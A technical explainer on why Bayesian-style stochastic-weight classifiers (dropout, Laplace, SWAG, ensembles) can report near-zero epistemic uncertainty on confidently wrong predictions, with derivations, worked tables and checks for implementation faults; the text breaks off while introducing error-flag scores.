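# Why some stochastic-weight methods report near-zero epistemic uncertainty on confidently wrong predictions

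## What do these methods measure, and what does the failure look like?

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of probabilities, one for each class. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit a set of examples. An ordinary network has one value for each weight and gives one list of probabilities per input. A stochastic-weight method draws several sets of weights at random, runs the same input through the network once with each set, and compares the predictions. Disagreement among the predictions is usually taken to mean that the training data didn't determine the answer, and agreement to mean that it did.

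Researchers developed these methods with uses such as driving and medical diagnosis in mind, where a wrong answer does much less harm if it is reported with high uncertainty. But on some inputs nearly every set of weights gives high probability to the same wrong class, so the predictions hardly differ and the method reports almost no uncertainty about the model.

### From one network to many

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. A distribution p(θ), the prior, says which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with p(D | θ), the probability of the data under those weights:

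$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. Many quite different weight settings fit the training set about equally well, and the posterior spreads its probability over them. Two such settings may give the same answer on every training image but different answers on a new one.

Ideally, a prediction for a new input x would average over the whole posterior. Nobody can do this exactly for a modern network. As Kirsch's lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* (2024) explain, the term p(D) requires an average over all possible weights, and there are millions of them to vary. Practitioners therefore replace the posterior with an approximation and the average with a finite sample:

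1. Draw one set of weights from the approximate posterior. This is a weight sample.
2. Run x through the network with those weights and keep the class probabilities.
3. Repeat until there are T predictions. The example code in Kirsch's slides uses 30.
4. Take the mean of the T lists of probabilities. This is the averaged prediction, and its most probable class is the answer.
5. Measure how far the T predictions differ from one another.

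The methods differ mainly in step 1.

- Variational inference starts from a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. The common choice gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation and treats every weight as independent of the others, which is the mean-field approximation.
- Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off units of the network at random. It leaves the switching on at prediction time, so each run uses a different thinned network.
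- SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that training passes through in its late stages.
- The Laplace approximation takes a network after training and puts a Gaussian around its weights, wide in directions where the training loss is flat and narrow where it rises steeply.
- Variational optimisers such as IVON learn a variance for each weight in the course of otherwise ordinary training.
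- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that practitioners train separately from different random starts. It draws no weights at prediction time, but steps 2 to 5 apply to it unchanged.

The *Theory Guide* for the software library Lightning UQ Box groups variational networks, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace and SWAG as Bayesian methods and lists deep ensembles separately. Deep ensembles are the natural comparison because their members can reach quite different solutions. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls them the gold standard and attributes the strongest uncertainty estimates to this kind of variety among solutions.

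### Three quantities from one set of predictions

The standard way to carry out step 5 uses entropy, which measures how evenly a list of probabilities spreads over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest, at ln C, when all C classes are equally probable. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

Let p₁, …, p_T be the predictions of the T weight samples and p̄ their mean. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to noise in the data, is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty, the part due to the model's lack of knowledge, is what remains:

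$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The remainder I is the mutual information between the class and the weights: the average reduction in uncertainty about the class that would come from learning which weights were the right ones. An equivalent formula makes the link to disagreement plain:

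$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_c p_{t,c}\,\ln\frac{p_{t,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

Each term measures how far one weight sample's prediction lies from the average. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the weight samples give identical probabilities.

Two sets of predictions can have nearly the same total uncertainty but split it between aleatoric and epistemic components in opposite ways. In Kirsch's three-class example, when every weight sample spreads probability almost evenly over the classes, total uncertainty is 1.099 nats, of which 1.083 is aleatoric and 0.016 epistemic. When each weight sample gives a nearly certain prediction but the predicted class varies between samples, the total is 1.098 nats, of which 1.084 is epistemic.

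Terminology varies across papers. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for mutual information but, in discussing Bayesian networks, calls the entropy of the averaged prediction "aleatoric", whereas this report calls it total uncertainty. More fundamentally, Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one class of models and epistemic under another. For example, uncertainty caused by blur in a photograph is aleatoric for a network that only ever receives blurred photographs, but epistemic for one that could have received a sharper input.

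### A worked example with four weight samples

The table shows an example with two classes, A and B, and four weight samples. It lists the probability that each sample assigns to A and the quantities, in nats, that follow from these probabilities.

| Probability of A in the four samples | Averaged prediction for A | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
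| 0.95, 0.05, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.262 | 0.431 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the second row, two samples strongly favour A and two strongly favour B. Mutual information is about 0.43 nats, well over half the total uncertainty, so any sensible threshold would flag the prediction. The third row has the same averaged prediction, but its mutual information is zero because the four samples match.

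The first row shows the problem. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, is 0.02 nats if the correct class is A and 3.91 nats, nearly 200 times as large, if it is B. Mutual information is 0.001 in both cases because it is calculated from the predictions alone, without the correct label.

If B is the correct class, the first row is a confident error, meaning that the averaged prediction gives high probability to the wrong class. It is also an undetected error, meaning that its epistemic uncertainty is below the user's threshold for flagging. The third row is an undetected error half the time but never a confident one, and its high total uncertainty would still give a user reason to be careful. The user has no such reason in the first row, where total and epistemic uncertainty are both low.

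The connection between mutual information and error depends on two assumptions. Some setting of the weights must describe the data exactly, and the posterior must accurately represent which setting that might be. Under those assumptions, Kirsch derives that the averaged prediction is the best available one, and that mutual information equals its expected regret, which is its loss in excess of a perfect predictor's. Mutual information is therefore a forecast of regret, made by treating each weight sample in turn as if it were the truth. In the first row, the forecast is 0.001 nats. If a perfect predictor would have given B a probability of 1, the actual regret is 3.91 nats. None of the four samples resembled that predictor, so averaging over them could not produce a larger forecast.

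### An airplane and an automobile

The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) gives an example using a photograph of an airplane from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Of 100 prediction samples, most give high probability to "automobile", and one gives "airplane" a probability of about 0.34. The averaged prediction is "automobile". Manchingal faults averaging for hiding an informative outlier.

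A simplified calculation suggests that averaging is only a small part of the problem. The discussion of the photograph doesn't include a value for mutual information, but we can compute one for a simplified version. Suppose 99 of 100 samples give "automobile" a probability of 1, and the remaining sample gives "automobile" 0.66 and "airplane" 0.34. Total uncertainty is then about 0.023 nats and mutual information about 0.016. The outlier supplies all the mutual information, but the value is still far below the 0.43 in the worked example. With fewer samples, the outlier may not appear at all. If one draw in a hundred behaves like this, 30 draws will include none about three-quarters of the time. Inspecting the samples before averaging, as Manchingal recommends, would reveal the outlier, but it might not help identify wrong predictions, because correct predictions may well have occasional outliers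 too.

The correct class for a second photograph in the same figure is "automobile". More samples favour "truck" than any other class, with "automobile" a close second, and the averaged prediction is again wrong. Here the mutual information would be high, because a near-even split between confident samples gives a value approaching ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This error, unlike the airplane, is therefore not a case of the failure.

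Manchingal does not name the model beside the figure, so it is not entirely clear how the 100 samples were produced. The most likely candidate is the Laplace Bridge network, a Bayesian baseline used elsewhere in the thesis. Manchingal and colleagues also took 100 prediction samples from this network and describe them as coming from "different posterior weights". But the network applies the Laplace approximation only to its last layer, then converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Predictions can be drawn directly from a Dirichlet, without drawing any weights. If the airplane's samples were drawn this way, they share every layer except the last and are not weight samples in the sense of step 1. Manchingal and colleagues also print a figure with the same caption but describe its upper case as one in which averaging is an advantage,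 which hardly fits an airplane labelled "automobile". The example illustrates the pattern, but it is weak evidence about networks whose weights are all random.

### What agreement between samples can and cannot tell a user

In theory, weight samples should disagree where the training data leave the answer open. Kirsch illustrates this with a classifier that takes a single number as input. Around −5, the training points all belong to one class, and every kind of uncertainty is low. Between −2 and 2 there are no training points, so different decision boundaries fit the data equally well, and total uncertainty and mutual information are both high. Around 4, the two classes overlap. Total uncertainty is high again, but mutual information is low because plentiful data show that the classes are mixed. More data would reduce the uncertainty between −2 and 2 but not around 4.

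The theory therefore also does not support users' frequent expectation that the samples will disagree on every error. Errors in the overlap region should have low mutual information, and so should some confident errors. If the averaged prediction gives 0.98 to its chosen class on 10,000 inputs, and those probabilities are accurate, about 200 of the answers will be wrong, even with a perfect posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg note that in the limit of unlimited data, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but noise in the data still causes mistakes.

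A failure in the proper sense therefore requires that the samples agree and that the model lacked the knowledge to justify their agreement. Such cases are easiest to recognise on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. Manchingal rotated a handwritten "3" from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, by up to 90 degrees in each direction. Every network in the comparison classified the digit correctly at rotations of 30 degrees or less and misclassified it as the angle grew. The entropy of the Laplace Bridge network did not rise significantly when its predictions became wrong. This entropy measures total uncertainty, which includes mutual information, so if the entropy stayed low, mutual information did too. The evidence is a single digit in a thesis that argues for a rival method, but in theory the samples should disagree on this sort of input.

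Averages over whole datasets are mixed. Manchingal trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and found that mean entropy was, as expected, higher on photographs of house numbers (0.83) than on the network's own test images (0.19). For ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the order was reversed, with a mean entropy of 2.47 on the network's own test images and 1.38 on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to lie outside its classes. These figures again measure total uncertainty, so they do not isolate disagreement between samples.

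Manchingal and colleagues use a measure closer to disagreement, called non-specificity, which grows with the range of probabilities that the samples cover. On a four-class version of CIFAR-10, its mean for the Laplace Bridge network was 0.03 on correct predictions and 0.29 on wrong ones; for a deep ensemble, the means were 0.08 and 0.66. On average, then, samples spread out more on errors. But the standard deviation on the Laplace Bridge network's errors was 0.22, nearly as large as the mean, so many of those errors could have hardly any spread, and the averages would hide them. A faster approximation of the same measure gave the Laplace Bridge network means of 0.56 on correct predictions and 0.61 on wrong ones, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the measure is computed.

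Part of the difficulty is that draws are expected to disagree under the exact posterior, which these methods only approximate. Gillis and Trappenberg report that researchers have compared approximations that need little computation with reference sampling that needs far more, and that the two often differ substantially. Agreement among draws from an approximation may therefore reflect the approximation as easily as the evidence.

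### Three explanations for the same number

A confident error with near-zero mutual information has three possible explanations, which are easy to confuse because they all produce the same value.

One explanation is that mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty, so it must be small when the averaged prediction is confident. Predictions from different weight samples may still disagree somewhat, but the reported value will be low.

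Another explanation is that the weight noise is too small. The approximate posterior is so narrow that the sampled networks are nearly identical, so their agreement adds almost no information beyond a single network's prediction. A wider distribution would have included weights that give a different answer.

Every weight sample may also have learned the same mistake. The samples may differ greatly and still share an error learned from the same data, in which case more noise of the same kind will not lead them to predict the correct class.

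All three explanations could apply to the airplane at once. Its averaged prediction was confident, so its mutual information could not be large. If only the last layer was random, the samples could not differ much. The photograph may also have looked so much like the automobiles in the training set that most networks trained on those images would have made the same mistake. A mutual information of 0.016 nats is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

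## Can epistemic uncertainty be high when the averaged prediction is confident?

Epistemic uncertainty measured by mutual information cannot be high when the averaged prediction is highly confident, because mutual information cannot exceed total uncertainty, which is then low. This holds for every stochastic-weight method, however much the weight samples differ. In practice, mutual information is often far below total uncertainty, because converting a network's scores into probabilities shrinks the differences between confident samples. Some other measures of disagreement can exceed total uncertainty, but those that depend on probabilities may still shrink for the same reason.

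### The ceiling on mutual information

The proof takes one line. Entropy is never negative, so subtracting the aleatoric part from the total cannot increase it:

$$I \;=\; H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) \;\le\; H(\bar p)$$

The two sides are equal only when every weight sample gives some class a probability of exactly 1.

Suppose that a classifier with ten classes has an averaged prediction of 0.99 for one class, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine. The ceiling is then

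$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{9} \approx 0.010 + 0.068 = 0.078 \text{ nats}$$

With ten classes, the largest possible entropy is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. When the averaged prediction gives one class a probability of 0.99, epistemic uncertainty can reach at most about 3% of that maximum. This limit assumes that the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over the other classes, which allows the most uncertainty. If it all goes to one class, the limit drops to 0.056 nats.

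| Highest probability in the averaged prediction | Ceiling with 2 classes (nats) | Ceiling with 10 classes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.792 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

When the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.9, the upper limit on mutual information is still well above zero, so if an error at that level has near-zero mutual information, something other than the limit must be keeping it low. At 0.99, a user with a threshold of 0.1 nats could never flag the prediction, however much the samples disagreed.

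Using few samples lowers the limit further. At an averaged confidence of 0.99, reaching the limit requires one sample in a hundred to be certain of another class. With 30 samples, the probabilities given to all other classes add up to only 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, so no sample can prefer another class. For two classes, this lowers the maximum mutual information from 0.056 nats to about 0.036.

### A confident network and a confident average

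"Confidently wrong" can describe a single network's prediction or the average over many weight samples. A single network may give the wrong class a probability of 0.99 while other weight samples disagree with it. If half of the samples give class A a probability of 0.99 and the other half give class B 0.99, every sample is confident, but the averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class and the mutual information is 0.637 nats. Stochastic-weight methods handle this case well, and people often have it in mind when they expect such methods to catch overconfident mistakes.

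When the averaged prediction is confident, mutual information is guaranteed to be low, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A low value on a confident error is therefore no evidence of a defect until someone compares it with the values for correct answers at equal confidence.

### How softmax hides disagreement

A classifier first gives each class a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

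$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference z between the two logits, and the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.00034 at z = 8. Because of this flattening, called saturation, a change in z that would greatly change an undecided prediction has little effect on a confident one.

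The effect on mutual information follows in two steps. Let z vary between weight samples with a small variance s². The probabilities then have a variance of about [p(1 − p)]²s², because a small change in z changes p by the slope times that change. Entropy as a function of p curves downwards, with second derivative −1/[p(1 − p)], so averaging it over the samples gives less than the entropy at the mean by about half the variance times this curvature. That shortfall is the mutual information:

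$$I \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{[p(1-p)]^2 s^2}{p(1-p)} \;=\; \frac{p(1-p)\,s^2}{2}$$

For an input where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives 0.125 nats and numerical integration gives 0.094. For another input with the same standard deviation but a mean of 8, the formula gives 0.00017 nats and integration gives 0.00028. The formula is off in both cases because a standard deviation of 1 is not really small. At a mean of 8, most of the discrepancy comes from occasional low draws of z, which raise the average probability of B from 0.00034 to 0.00055. Using that average in the formula also gives 0.00028.

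The same spread in logits yields about 340 times less mutual information when the logits are centered on 8 rather than 0. The ceiling explains only part of the drop. Around 8, the ceiling is 0.0047 nats, and mutual information reaches about 6% of that.

The arithmetic is correct, but mutual information estimates regret on the assumption that the weight samples cover the truth. If the true value of z is drawn from the distribution around 8, B is the correct class about once in 1,800 cases, and even a perfect predictor would have only slightly lower loss on average. A sample would have to lie eight standard deviations below the mean to make B the more probable class. If B is correct much more often than that 1-in-1,800 rate, the distribution of logits is in the wrong place or far too narrow, and a different summary of the same probabilities will not fix the problem.

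### Splitting mutual information by class

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, extend the same approximation to any number of classes. They expand the entropy around the averaged prediction and obtain one contribution per class:

$$I \;\approx\; \sum_k C_k, \qquad C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

The split works because entropy is a sum with one term per class, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. There is also an exact split, in which class k contributes the average of p_k ln(p_k / p̄_k). Toure and Stephens prefer the approximate split because it shows directly how each class's contribution depends on the variance.

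Dividing by p̄_k is meant to counter a bias against rare classes. A probability's variance cannot exceed p̄_k(1 − p̄_k), so it must be small when the mean is near 0 or 1. For a class with a mean probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.0099, but C_k can still reach 0.495. The variance-based measure in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reportedly sums the raw variances and so lacks this correction. In the example with logits around 8, the two raw variances sum to about one millionth.

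A variational network with 30 weight samples graded 7,948 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The sum of the contributions ranked the images almost exactly as mutual information did (rank correlation 0.998). The network graded 107 eyes with severe disease as healthy, and their mean mutual information was 0.024 nats. This was twice the mean for healthy eyes that it graded correctly (0.012), but slightly below the mean for severe cases that it graded correctly (0.026). About half of the 0.024 came from the contribution of the grade "moderate", which suggests that the uncertainty in these errors was mostly between healthy and moderate and hardly involved the correct grade.

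The approximation breaks down when a few samples lie far from the rest. Toure and Stephens check for this by comparing the next term of the expansion with C_k:

$$\rho_k = \frac{|m_{3,k}|}{3\,\bar p_k\,\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}$$

Here m₃,ₖ is the third central moment of p_k, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. A value above 0.3 is treated as a warning, though this threshold is a practical tolerance, not a universal constant. For the contribution of the rare severe grade, 63% of the images passed with the variational network and only 22% with Monte Carlo dropout. Having many classes can also inflate the sum, because it involves dividing by many tiny probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the sum exceeded exact mutual information by 17% for one variational network and by 89% for dropout.

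The approximation can be at its worst on confident predictions. Suppose that 99 of 100 samples are certain of A and one is certain of B. Exact mutual information is at its ceiling of 0.056 nats, but the two class contributions sum to 0.5, and ρ for class B is about 33. A high sum on a confident prediction may therefore be approximation error, although it can still be useful as a score. When Toure and Stephens trained networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on Japanese characters, the sum ranked a random character above a random item of clothing 73.5% of the time, compared with 72.4% for mutual information.

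### What happens far from the training data

Saturation matters most where logits are large, and in one common type of network they grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. A ReLU network, in which each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero, is linear in pieces. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, take an input, multiply one of its features by an ever larger factor, and follow the result:

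1. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the input eventually enters one region and stays there.
2. If the matrix V for that region has no zero entries, every logit heads for plus or minus infinity as the feature grows.
3. Softmax saturates, and the probabilities stop changing.
4. The same thing happens to every weight sample, each in its own final region, so measures based on the probabilities settle as well.

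They prove the last step for four measures: the highest class probability, the variance of the probabilities across samples, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information. All four converge to fixed values as the input becomes stranger, whereas a useful warning would keep rising. In his thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) remarks that this was not obvious in advance, since one might have hoped that Bayesian methods and more sophisticated measures would correct the overconfidence of single networks.

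However, a fixed value need not be low. Ulmer and Cinà do not establish how the final level depends on the variety among the samples, but another of their results determines it in most cases. If no two logits grow at the same rate, the probability of one class approaches 1 far from the data. If this happens in every sample, aleatoric uncertainty vanishes and mutual information equals total uncertainty, its upper bound. Mutual information then depends only on how the samples divide between classes, not on the size of the logits. It is zero if all 30 samples predict the same class, 0.146 nats if one of the 30 predicts a different class, and 0.693 nats if they split evenly between two classes.

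The proof moves only one real-valued feature at a time and has no equivalent for categories or words. Its main assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis, although only about 6.3% of the plotted points in one of the paper's illustrations violated it. The proof does not cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can reach the limit, and the theorem is a better guide to tables of medical measurements than to images. In the paper's experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty appeared for dropout and for an ordinary deep ensemble, but were less apparent for an ensemble trained in a way that encourages its members to differ.

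### Can another measure escape?

The main information-theoretic rival leaves out the averaged prediction and compares the weight samples with one another. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, propose the expected pairwise divergence:

$$K = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\sum_c p_{t,c}\ln\frac{p_{t,c}}{p_{u,c}}$$

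They object to mutual information because it uses the averaged prediction in place of the true model, when there may be no plausible setting of the weights that predicts anything like the average. K equals mutual information plus the divergence of the average from each sample, so it is never smaller than mutual information. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) gives formulas for comparing samples with the average, the average with samples, and samples with one another.

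A more direct approach is to measure the variance of the logits instead of the probabilities. Toure and Stephens point out that the variance of a probability vanishes near 0 and 1 however much the sampled logits differ, but they do not test logit variance as a score.

The table shows these measures for the two earlier inputs and a third, for which 99 of 100 samples have a logit difference of +10 and one has −10. All values are in nats except those in the first and last rows.

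| Measure | Spread of 1 around 0 | Spread of 1 around 8 | One dissenter in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction for A | 0.50 | 0.9994 | 0.99 |
| Total uncertainty (the ceiling) | 0.693 | 0.0047 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0.094 | 0.00028 | 0.056 |
| Sum of per-class contributions | 0.087 | 0.00047 | 0.498 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.207 | 0.00055 | 0.198 |
| Variance of the logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3.96 |

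Unlike mutual information, pairwise divergence (K) can exceed total uncertainty. With one dissenting sample, K is more than three times total uncertainty, and it would double if the logits were ±20. But when the logits are all around 8, K is still almost zero. For two classes and normally distributed logits with variance s², K equals s² times the average of p(1 − p). This is the same factor that shrinks mutual information, and for small s, K is about twice mutual information. K therefore helps when a few samples confidently contradict the rest, but hardly helps when every sample confidently predicts the same class.

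The pairwise divergence can also be unstable. In the simplified version of Manchingal's airplane example, all samples but one give "airplane" zero probability, so the divergence involves division by zero and is infinite. In software, the reported value would depend on how the program rounds very small probabilities.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet by counting how often an unusual image scores higher than an ordinary one. On ImageNet-O, pairwise divergence raised the figure for dropout from 68.2% to 72.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, it raised the figure for an ensemble of last layers from 69.4% to 81.3%, though total uncertainty alone reached 81.9%. For an ensemble of separately trained networks, the figure barely changed on ImageNet-O and fell slightly on ImageNet-A. The gains are uneven, and because the task was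 to tell datasets apart, they don't show that the measure identifies confident errors.

Only the variance of the logit difference avoids both the ceiling and saturation, since the same spread gives a variance of 1 whether the differences are centred on 0 or on 8. However, it does not distinguish these two cases, even though a spread of 1 regularly changes the answer around 0 and practically never does around 8. With more than two classes, the variance should still be computed on differences between logits, because adding the same number to all of a sample's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. The variance of raw logits can therefore be large even when the samples make identical predictions. For a ReLU network far from the data, the variance of the logit differences would keep growing wherever those differences grow at different rates across samples, unlike the four measures of Ulmer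 and Cinà. But if the sampled weights hardly differ, the logits hardly differ either, and this variance is as low as the other measures.

### Is the decomposition itself at fault?

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual argument for splitting entropy in this way. Fixing one hypothesis, here one set of weights, removes the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, so the remaining entropy must be aleatoric.

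Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information captures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. They consider a learner that has no information about the probability of a class and gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. Its mutual information is only 0.19 nats, with another 0.5 nats assigned to aleatoric uncertainty. A learner that has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, and gives those two equal weight, has more information, yet its mutual information is the maximum, 0.69 nats.

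They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they are measured on the same scale, aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero, even when the data are noisy. This objection applies to the ceiling, which exists because epistemic uncertainty is one part of the sum.

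A defender of mutual information can reply that, under Kirsch's assumptions, it equals the expected regret of the averaged prediction, which is the prediction the user acts on, and that it was never meant to measure ignorance in general. By the same reasoning, pairwise divergence is the expected regret of someone who relies on a single randomly chosen weight sample, which few users do.

Researchers also disagree about what the strong correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates means. Toure and Stephens report that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.88 between the two on CIFAR-10, and concluded that current methods fail to separate them. De Jong and colleagues replied that valid estimates must correlate wherever noisy inputs are also the unfamiliar ones. They propose testing instead whether each estimate stays the same when the other kind of uncertainty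 changes. Deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition did best on that test, but no method fully passed.

The experiments by Wimmer and colleagues are harder to answer. They trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 1% of the images. With so little data the networks performed poorly, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high, but it was mostly low. Only the Laplace approximation on MNIST behaved much as theory predicts, with epistemic uncertainty that started high and fell as the data grew. Every run used the same formula, so the difference between the two methods on MNIST must come from their predictions. Toure and Stephens similarly found that the method of approximating the posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of uncertainty measure.

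## How do you find these errors in a labelled test set?

You can find undetected errors by comparing each averaged prediction with its label and listing the wrong ones whose mutual information is below a fixed threshold. The list may be unreliable, because a bug can produce zeros unrelated to the posterior, and some of the listed errors may be correct predictions on mislabelled images.

### Rule out faults first

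*Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) explains that Monte Carlo dropout needs a different random mask on each run. Deep learning libraries switch dropout off in evaluation mode, so a program can easily run the same network 30 times. Mutual information is then zero for every input. Resetting the random seed before each run has the same effect. Both faults can be checked for on inputs where the averaged prediction is close to an even split. Even a little weight noise should change the probabilities there, so identical predictions point to a fault.

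A partial fault is harder to spot. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a program that splits its 30 runs into chunks of five to save memory. If such a program reset the seed at the start of each chunk, it would produce only five distinct weight samples, and mutual information would be low but not zero. You can detect this by counting the distinct predictions for one input.

Dropout may also be active in only some of the layers. According to *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), earlier work on a Transformer found that Monte Carlo dropout beat the confidence of a single run only when every dropout layer was active. In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) deliberately limited dropout to four layers in the middle of a large network, because a dropout layer after every convolution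 made training too slow.

Rounding can erase small differences between confident samples. In 16-bit arithmetic, a probability above about 0.9998 rounds to 1, which happens when the logit difference exceeds 8.3. In 32-bit arithmetic, it happens when the logit difference exceeds about 17.3. Mutual information is also the difference between two nearly equal entropies, so a true value of 0.0003 nats can come out as zero or negative. Computing the log-probabilities directly from the logits in 64-bit arithmetic avoids most of these errors.

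The last possible cause to rule out is drawing too few samples. If a fraction q of all weight samples would predict a different class from the rest, the chance that T draws include none of them is (1 − q)^T. The table shows this chance for q = 5%, along with the average mutual information a program would compute over many such inputs, assuming that every sample puts all its probability on one class. With unlimited draws, the mutual information would be 0.199 nats.

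| Draws | Chance of missing every dissenter | Average mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 21% | 0.179 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.193 |

Between 50 and 100 draws, the average rises by only 3%, but the share of inputs with a false zero falls from 8% to 0.6%. An average that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence that each input has enough draws, but *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) used this criterion when it tested 10 to 100 runs on brain tumour scans.

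Published checks on the number of draws mostly find that a moderate number is enough, but they too measure averages. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 dropout runs and found no significant change with 50 or 500. In *CheXmask-U* (2025), a study of anatomical landmarks in chest X-rays, the correlation between dropout uncertainty and error rose from 0.52 with 10 runs to 0.59 with 50, then stayed there up to 200. Ensembles of five to ten networks are at greater risk of missing improbable predictions. Wimmer and colleagues warn that so few members will miss them systematically, which particularly affects the epistemic estimate.

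Using extra weight samples only for the errors keeps the computation manageable. Running 500 errors through 1,000 weight samples takes 500,000 forward passes, the same number as running a test set of 10,000 through 50 samples. Any correct predictions used for comparison need as many samples as the errors, because the estimate of mutual information tends to rise with the number of samples.

### Fix a threshold on separate data

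The threshold should come from validation data, since a threshold tuned on the test set will look better than it is. Mukhoti and Gal suggest using the mean uncertainty over the validation set, or a value at a chosen fraction of the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) uses the median, which flags about half of all inputs however small their uncertainty. None of these rules depends on how many errors the user can tolerate.

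Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, starts from a target error rate instead:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the validation labels. Gogulapati took 21 quantiles of the scores on a separate set of images.
2. For each candidate, count the m validation inputs that it accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate of accepted inputs. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors among m inputs would have only a small, chosen probability.
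4. Keep the candidates whose bound lies below the target, and choose the one that accepts the most inputs.

Gogulapati tried this on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, which has no weight samples, but the steps work for any uncertainty score. The target was an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images. With entropy as the score, the chosen threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 validation images, and the network misclassified 15 of them. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but the upper bound was 4.0% because it had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. On the test set, the threshold accepted 84.8% of the images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those.

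With only 250 validation images, a score that measured distance from typical training images could not meet the 5% target at any threshold. The same could happen with mutual information if it is near zero for too many errors. The guarantee covers only future inputs from the same source as the validation data.

### Cross-tabulate errors and flags

In a constructed example with 10,000 test images, the averaged prediction is wrong on 500. The threshold flags 1,000 images, and 350 of these are errors.

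| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Correct | 650 | 8,850 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Mukhoti and Gal derive three scores from such a table. They counted small patches of street scenes, but *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) applies the same formulas to whole images:

$$\text{share of errors flagged} = \frac{350}{500} = 0.70$$

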